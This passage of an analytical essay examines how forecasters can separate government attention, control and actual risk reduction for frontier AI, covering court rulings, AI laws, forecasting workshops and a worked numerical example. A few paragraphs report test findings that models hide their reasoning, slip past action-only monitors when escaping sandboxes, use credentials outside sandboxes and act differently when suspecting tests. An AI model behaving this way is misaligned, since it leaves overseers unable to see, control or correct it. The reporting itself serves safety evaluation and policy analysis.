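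The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in mid-November that the ruling still stood.

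The government imposed a severe penalty and did not get what it originally wanted, because Anthropic went to court rather than give up its restrictions. The designation may still have made other companies more willing to comply, since they now know how the government can punish a refusal, but nobody has measured that. It could easily increase catastrophic risk, because a limit on autonomous weapons is itself a safeguard. A forecast of "more government control" of AI would have been right both when one department punished Anthropic for insisting on safeguards and when, within five months, another suspended its models because a safeguard had failed.

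### Laws in Europe, the American states and China

Outside Washington, officials have mostly relied on published law.

| Rule | What companies must do | What officials can do about a breach | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Test the most powerful models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and order a model off the market | Duties began in August 2025, and enforcement in August 2026 |
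| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents | Seek up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a similar framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Starts in January 2027 |
| China's rules on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register before offering certain services to the public | Order a service to stop | In force since August 2023 |
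| China's proposed export controls | Get permission to export any of 23 AI technologies | Refuse permission | Draft published in October 2026 |

Belfield cited the EU's law to Campos as evidence in 2022, when it was a draft, and correctly predicted that it would bind the makers of general-purpose models, including American ones that sell in Europe. The European Commission can now do under a published procedure what the Commerce Department did by private letter. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, until as late as December 2027, but it left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

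In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is no record yet of how it treats companies that don't comply.

California's law probably changed little at first, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before 2025. It matters more if one of them later wants to abandon its framework, because doing so without a replacement would breach the law. The law also requires companies to report incidents to the state, which gives officials information they could not previously demand. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In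 the same order he promised a "minimally burdensome" federal framework, as EY notes, but Congress has not passed one.

China has the most direct control over public release because its regulators can stop a chatbot before anyone uses it. Their rules are largely about content, including a requirement to uphold "core socialist values", so their assessments are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. China's proposed export controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, according to its commerce ministry. They would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. They would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases, so they would not stop a hacker in another country from using a Chinese model they had already downloaded.

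### Has any risk gone down?

Cyberattack is the only risk with a public record of harm, and it has risen. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. People think AI was involved in many of these breaches, but the figures don't show how many, and publicity about the attacks may also make companies report more. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

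As far as anyone knows, governments did not cause this rise. It began after the June order, so the order did not prevent it, though it might have been worse without American vetting. The British agency says that attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Vetting an American company's release does nothing about the open models, and choosing the company's first 20 customers does little about resale months later. The agency also thought that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so a government that made hospitals and utilities install updates might have prevented more harm than one that tested models.

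The only evidence about a catastrophe in which developers lose control of a model comes from tests, and several results are getting worse. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that the latest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which overseers could otherwise read, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. When testers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The British government paid for this knowledge, and it is valuable, but the institute, like the Huawei inspection centre in Banbury, cannot order a company to fix anything.

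A few results have improved. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. But the British institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. There is no public evidence that a government caused the improvement.

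OpenAI's pauses are the best example of a developer slowing down for safety. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says frontier training now runs without live internet access and the company can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

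The second pause began nine days before the companies signed the White House accord, so the accord cannot have started it. OpenAI attributes it to the incident. Officials may have pressed the company privately, especially if VandeHei is right that they have held back several models, but no one has reported that they ordered either pause. Private testers had more visible influence. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, reported in October that it found gaps in how OpenAI watched its AI agents, including training runs that nobody monitored when the work began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

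### The best case for access and testing

The strongest evidence that government testing has reduced a risk comes from fixes that companies made to particular flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer for the user. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Britain's institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering changes.

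In this case one can trace each step: officials had access, they found weaknesses that the company had missed, and the company then changed its product. The biological safeguards matter most, because they help prevent one of the catastrophes that people fear most. Someone else might have found the same weaknesses later, or a criminal might have found them first, so testing at least shortened the time they were open. Anthropic also says that the American and British governments, outside organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and that nobody found a universal bypass.

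The June suspension can also be defended, even if the flaw behind it was minor. Officials learned that they could get a model withdrawn within hours, and companies learned that officials were willing to do it. This would be very valuable if a later model turned out to be truly dangerous. Fear of a sudden recall also gives companies a reason to test more before release. Anthropic objects that the standard applied in June would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can prevent every bypass. It wants Congress to create a transparent process for blocking unsafe models. Anthropic could be right even if the suspension was useful, because a threat that companies cannot predict may make them cautious about the wrong things, such as harmless programming requests that look like hacking.

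How much risk this removes depends heavily on whether blocked attackers switch to other models. As an invented example, suppose that models under government testing account for 40% of the risk of a disastrous AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and that testing stops half of the attackers who would have used them. The risk falls by 20%. If three quarters of the stopped attackers switch to an untested open model that works equally well, it falls by only 5%. Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 could do what got Fable 5 suspended suggests that switching is easy, at least for minor attacks. Switching would have been much harder for the most advanced attacks, which only Mythos-class models could carry out in June, so the case for testing is strongest there.

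## How can a forecast keep the three apart?

Forecasters have estimated the probability of many government actions on AI, but very few have estimated how those actions would change the risk of a catastrophe. Readers can easily mistake a forecast of government action for a forecast of safety.

### The 2025 workshop

The most careful forecast of American government control comes from an online workshop held in 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy took part for three hours. Participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. They looked at data on past technologies, discussed their disagreements and gave final forecasts, which the organizers averaged. This procedure, known as IDEA (investigate,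 discuss, estimate, aggregate), does not require a consensus.

Participants had to assume that by the end of 2035 somebody in the United States would build an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a state-led project would build and acquire the first such system. The professional forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants were very unsure, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%.

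A project counted as state-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and also acquired the finished model. The government did not need to make daily technical decisions or hold the only copy.

The organizers gave two examples that would not meet the definition. In one, the law requires companies to give the government a copy of any model with certain military abilities, but officials have no part in the training. In the other, the White House gets a daily report on a leading company's training run and can stop the run for safety or security reasons, but the president never intervenes, and the company trains and releases the model unhindered.

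That president has a great deal of control over training but does not use it, so the risk falls only if the company takes more care because it knows the president could step in. The 34% covers only state-led projects, so halting several dangerous training runs would not count unless the government also acquired the model. A state-led project would count whether it raced to beat China or stopped at the first sign of danger.

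Participants also split the 34% among five forms of project:

| Form of state-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates several labs | 14% |
| One private company builds the model under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government lab builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| The government takes over a private project midway | 4% |
| The government legally compels one company to build it | 3% |

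Four participants thought the government would not want to pick a winner, which favours the first form. Four doubted that government labs could catch up with industry. If a state-led project succeeded, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. These forms could affect risk quite differently, since merging the leading labs might end the commercial race between them, while a contract with one company would leave the others racing.

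The workshop's data covered 35 past American innovations in five groups. The state led 23% of the historically important AI models, 40% of the general-purpose technologies, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, 63% of the ambitious scientific projects and 78% of the megaprojects. A statistical tool that gave all five groups equal weight produced an estimate of 59%, with an interval from 21% to 88%.

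Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing the data, but still ended far below 59%. They may have been stubborn, but they also had reasons that historical data could not capture. Four thought the tenfold system might arrive within several years, before the government had a plan. Three expected the government to acquire such a system only after a company had built it, which would not count. So the 34% depends partly on how soon people expect the technology. The organizers also warn that the true uncertainty could be wider than the interval.

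### A base rate from past innovations

Another estimate uses only historical data. Bill Anderson-Samways compiled data on about 27 important innovations from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. A research fellow used his data to estimate that the US government had controlled 28% of these innovations, meaning it could make at least half of the important decisions about their development and deployment.

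The rate was 35% for innovations made during the world wars and the Cold War, and 19% for the rest. It was 38% for projects that would cost more than a billion dollars at today's scale, and 24% for cheaper ones. Adjusting for the likely cost of AGI or for a cold war with China raised the overall figure only to 30% or 31%.

A reader objected that the labels looked wrong. The aeroplane and the decoding of the human genome both counted as free of government control, although the big American aircraft manufacturers worked for the government during the Second World War, and the US government started the genome project and paid for much of it. The fellow replied that the labels were based on who made the original breakthrough, which for the aeroplane was the Wright brothers. The reader answered that by this logic the government could never control AI, because researchers invented neural networks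 with little state involvement. This is a strong objection, since forecasters care about who will control the most capable systems, not who first had the idea.

The labels matter because the sample has only 27 cases. Counting both the aeroplane and the genome as fully government-controlled would raise the base rate from 28% to 35%. Even if the labels were perfect and the sample random, the data would be compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 47%.

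The 28% is also lower than most of the workshop's rates partly because the fellow's sample includes innovations that came wholly or partly from other countries, which Washington had less chance to control. The workshop's organizers left those innovations out. A forecaster who already assumes that an American team will build the system should put more weight on the workshop's data.

### What Metaculus forecasters expect

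Metaculus is a public platform that combines many people's predictions. In October 2026, its forecasters gave an 11% chance that the group that builds the first AGI would be part of a government project, and an 87% chance that it would be part of a for-profit corporation. Their median date was February 2028 for a project towards AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes, and November 2030 for AGI itself. Somewhat different groups of people made these forecasts, but together they suggest that a huge government project could start well before AGI without being the one that builds it.

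In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 23% chance that the US government would control an American AI company or project before 2029. The figure had been 20% in late 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). They gave a 9% chance of an agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI before 2029. Another group of Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance of an American law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030.

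Metaculus' most popular question on AI law, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, attracted 820 forecasters and showed a 21% chance for 2026. The reasons listed for a lower number included a "watered down" executive order.

| Event | Probability | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| A state-led project builds the first tenfold system, if Americans build it by 2035 | 34% | Control, in one strict form |
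| A government project builds the first AGI | 11% | State involvement, and perhaps control |
| The US government controls an AI company or project before 2029 | 23% | Control over a company or project |
| An American law requires cybersecurity around AI models before 2030 | 85% | Legal power, one step towards control |
| An American law or order puts a new safety requirement on developers in 2026 | 21% | Legal power, one step towards control |
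| The United States and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 | 9% | A promise to use control |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 1% | The level of risk, whatever governments do |

The 1% for extinction comes from the October forecasts. It is a single probability, so it cannot show whether governments reduced the risk.

### Forecasts that include the effect on risk

A few forecasters have estimated a risk both with and without a policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, then fell to 0.4% if AI companies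 also stopped users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

That is a forecast of risk reduction, and the cut is 0.85 percentage points, or about two thirds of the risk. But it combines the companies' measures with a legal requirement, so it cannot show how much of the cut the state would cause.

Forecasts from a workshop in May 2023 separated a policy from its effect more cleanly. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports forecasts by about 20 people, with five or six answering each question. They gave a 7% chance of a rule by 2027 to stop AI agents from calling the models they run on in ways that might let the agents repeatedly improve themselves. They put the chance of this self-improvement at 67% with the rule and 90% without it.

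Together these three numbers imply an overall chance of 88.4%, only 1.6 points below the figure without the rule. If the rule had an even chance of passing, the overall chance would be 78.5%. Aldred concludes that campaigning for the rule could have a large effect, but this follows only if the 23-point gap measures the rule's effect. The gap would understate the benefit if a government passed the rule only after a frightening incident, when agents were already close to improving themselves. It would overstate the benefit if cautious countries both passed the rule and built AI more slowly.

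### How good have AI policy forecasts been?

Forecasters have a short track record on AI policy, and most of it concerns laws. The final forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was a 1% chance of a binding federal AI law by the end of 2025, and no such law passed. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) closed at 99% and resolved yes in July 2024. Both final forecasts were right, but the answers were nearly obvious by then, so earlier forecasts would be a better test.

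Participants in the 2023 workshop gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. Less than six months later, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to introduce such a requirement within 90 days, according to the passage quoted in Manifold's *Will the AI compute/training reporting requirements in §4.2*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The participants therefore underestimated how quickly the government would act, although 15% would have been close to right as the chance of a lasting rule. One missed event cannot show that 15% was a bad estimate, since events with that probability should happen about one time in seven.

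Traders can also mistake attention for control. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, people bet on the same question about 2026 that Metaculus's 820 forecasters answered. In a comment on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, an automated trader raised its estimate from 12% to 45% after the White House said it was studying an order to vet models before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order, when it came in June, was voluntary.

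Forecasters have been worse at predicting AI itself. Most participants in the biosecurity study thought that no AI would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. A state that needs three years to act may therefore have less time than forecasters assume.

### Writing separate questions

Long-term questions about catastrophe are the most important, but nobody can score them for decades, while short-term questions are easy to score but may have little to do with catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. They recommend a portfolio of both kinds of question, with groups of early indicators that each have a different link to the long-term danger.

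Conditional trees, a method that McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested in *Conditional Trees*, can produce good indicators. An indicator is useful if its outcome would greatly change a forecaster's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters. The long-term question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus now hosts that question, the four most informative indicators, and four pairs of forecasts that estimate the long-term outcome if each indicator does or does not occur.

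Resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true, also need to keep attention, control and risk reduction apart. The 2023 workshop's participants expected little "meaningful" policy from Washington before 2027, where "meaningful" meant appreciably reducing existential risk. Even if Congress passes a law, nobody can look up whether it reduced that risk. The participants also gave an 80% chance of a "moderate catastrophe" by 2030, defined as a disaster that led a senior official of one of five major powers to express concern in public. That definition uses government attention to measure harm, so a disaster would not count if no such official publicly expressed concern.

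A question should also contain only one prediction. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews a prediction that Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the order. Whether Trump would issue the order and whether the Court would strike it down should have been separate questions.

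The question about 2026 on Metaculus and Manifold avoids most of these problems. Only a law or executive order that puts a new safety requirement on private companies counts, and the requirement must depend on a model's general capabilities. Funding and conditions on government purchases do not count. Even so, the question misses the year's clearest case of control, the Commerce Department letter that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the letter was neither a law nor an executive order.

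Here are three model questions that measure attention, control and risk reduction separately.

*Will at least 4% of congressional committee hearings in 2027 have AI as their main subject?* This question measures attention. The committees' published schedules provide the total number of hearings, and a hearing counts as being about AI if its title or official summary names AI. The search terms must include "Super Intelligence", the term that the federal government adopted in September 2026, or the change of vocabulary would look like a collapse in attention. The threshold should be close to the previous year's share, or the answer would be too easy to predict.

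*Before 2029, will a US federal agency keep a frontier model off the market for at least 14 days when its developer wanted to sell it?* This question measures government control. The model must be among the most capable general-purpose models at the time, and there must be evidence that the developer wanted to sell it, such as a public objection, a court filing or an earlier release. The suspension of Fable 5 would have counted. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol would be harder to judge, because the company agreed to it.

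A panel should decide such cases. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" for questions that have no clear source to settle them. The panel would need to wait a year or two for evidence about secret interventions, some of which would probably never come to light.

*Suppose that from 2028 the US government requires frontier developers to fix failures in their safeguards against biological misuse before releasing a model. What is the chance that humans cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people before 2036? What is the chance if the government does not require this?* The difference between the two probabilities measures risk reduction. Forecasters must imagine that a coin toss decides whether the rule exists, so that they don't infer from its adoption how dangerous AI has become. A second question that resolves sooner could ask how often expert testers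 get dangerous biological help from a new model within a fixed number of hours.

A pair of conditional forecasts can never be fully checked, because only one of the two conditions occurs. On Metaculus, 12 forecasters expected AI capable of developing AI software in July 2028 if the United States restricted computing power before 2026, and in April 2027 if it did not. The United States did not impose the restriction, so the first forecast became void, and nobody can check whether a restriction would have delayed such AI by 15 months.

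### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the risk of a particular AI catastrophe is 10% if the government does nothing effective. The government has a 95% chance of paying attention. If it does, it has a 40% chance of gaining control over developers, so the chance of control is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%. The 40% accounts for the many steps at which implementation can fail.

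Control can have three effects. There is a 35% chance that it halves the risk to 5%, a 25% chance that it raises the risk to 13%, perhaps by starting a race with another country, and a 40% chance that it makes no difference. The average risk under control is then:

0.35 × 5% + 0.25 × 13% + 0.40 × 10% = 9%

Without control, the risk stays at 10%. The overall risk is therefore:

0.38 × 9% + 0.62 × 10% = 9.62%

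The chance that government control cuts the risk is 0.38 × 0.35, or 13.3%. A forecaster could truthfully say that the government is 95% likely to be heavily involved and still expect that involvement to cut the risk by less than 0.4 percentage points.

Attention may also help without control. Companies might test more carefully because officials and journalists are watching, for example. Suppose that this cuts the risk by a twentieth, to 9.5%. Attention without control has a probability of 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, so the overall risk becomes:

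0.38 × 9% + 0.57 × 9.5% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 9.34%

The overall risk barely changes, but the chance that it falls at all rises from 13.3% to 70.3%. A forecast that "the government will reduce the risk" is therefore too vague to be useful unless it gives the size of the reduction.

The next table leaves out this effect of attention and changes one or two inputs at a time.

| Change to the example | Overall risk | Chance that control cuts the risk |
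|---|---|---|
| None | 9.62% | 13.3% |
| Attention is certain | 9.60% | 14% |
| The chance of control given attention is 80% | 9.24% | 26.6% |
| Control has a 25% chance of halving the risk and a 35% chance of raising it to 13% | 9.92% | 9.5% |
| The best result of control is a risk of 1% instead of 5% | 9.09% | 13.3% |
| The worst result of control is a risk of 20% instead of 13% | 10.29% | 13.3% |
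| The chance of control is 80% and its worst result is 20% | 10.57% | 26.6% |

Making attention certain changes almost nothing. Doubling the chance of control helps when control is good on average and hurts when it is bad. In the last row, the government is twice as likely to cut the risk as in the original example, yet the overall risk is higher. The turning point is a worst result of 17% risk, where control makes no difference on average. Someone who wants to know whether more government control would help should therefore spend most of their effort on estimating what control would do, particularly how bad it could be.

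The example assumes that governments are equally likely to take control whether AI is very dangerous or fairly safe. If they mostly step in when the danger is high, control can look harmful even when it helps, just as safety inspections can look harmful if inspectors mostly visit dangerous workplaces. Imagining that a coin toss decides whether governments take control, as in the third model question, prevents this mistake.

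### Can anyone score a forecast of risk reduction?

Forecasts of risk reduction are hard to score, and one could object that forecasters should therefore keep to laws and institutions. Suppose one person puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 9.62%, because they disagree about the government's effect on it. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores, which square the gap between forecast and outcome, are 0.0100 and 0.0093. That difference is too small to show who understood the government's effect better.

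But anyone who supports a rule because it will prevent disasters is already assuming that it reduces the risk, even if they give no estimate. Writing down a number lets others challenge that assumption. Some parts of the estimate are also easy to score. Forecasters can later check whether an agency gained the power to stop a release and whether it used that power. Repeated tests can show whether safeguards improved, though not how much the improvement lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

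Karger and his colleagues offer a partial solution for the rest, called reciprocal scoring. Skilled forecasters work in separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer, so they get feedback within days on questions that events won't settle for decades. The two teams could estimate a catastrophe's probability with and without a rule, and each would have a reason to think hard about what careful people would conclude.

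This method rewards agreement with other good forecasters, who may all be wrong. In the biosecurity study, both experts and superforecasters expected the dangerous AI capabilities to take until 2030, so two teams could have predicted each other well and still missed what AI could already do. Karger and colleagues accept that such scores are an imperfect substitute and want to check them against questions that have objective answers. Discussion does not guarantee agreement, and the views of participants in the 2025 workshop hardly converged. When forecasters still disagree, the range of estimates and the assumptions behind them are more informative than a single average.

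### Is state involvement a good enough proxy?

The other objection is practical. Perhaps forecasters can use state involvement as a rough measure of safety, because it is easy to observe and a government usually has to get involved before it can reduce a risk.

Government control is better evidence of safety than this suggests. Ten of the twenty historical cases scored earlier had high government control. The risk clearly fell in five of those ten and probably fell in a sixth. In the other ten cases, it probably fell in two and clearly fell in none. Hand-picked cases cannot supply a base rate, but these counts are consistent with control making success more likely. All twenty cases had some state involvement, including the ones that ended badly, so involvement alone does not distinguish the cases where risk fell from those where it did not.

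A high probability of government involvement can also mean very little if involvement is defined broadly. On Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), only three people had made forecasts, and they gave a 75% chance that the US government would at least "softly" nationalize a frontier company. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* shows how broad such a term can be. It counts a company under direct federal oversight as softly nationalized if the government meets just one condition in each of two categories, while total nationalization can mean that all staff become federal employees and the government owns all the research. Reading the 75% as the chance of a government takeover, or as an estimate of the danger, would be a serious mistake.

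A forecast of control is still useful as an upper limit. If attention alone doesn't reduce the risk, a government with a 38% chance of gaining control has at most a 38% chance of reducing it. But the limit doesn't show whether control would raise the risk instead.
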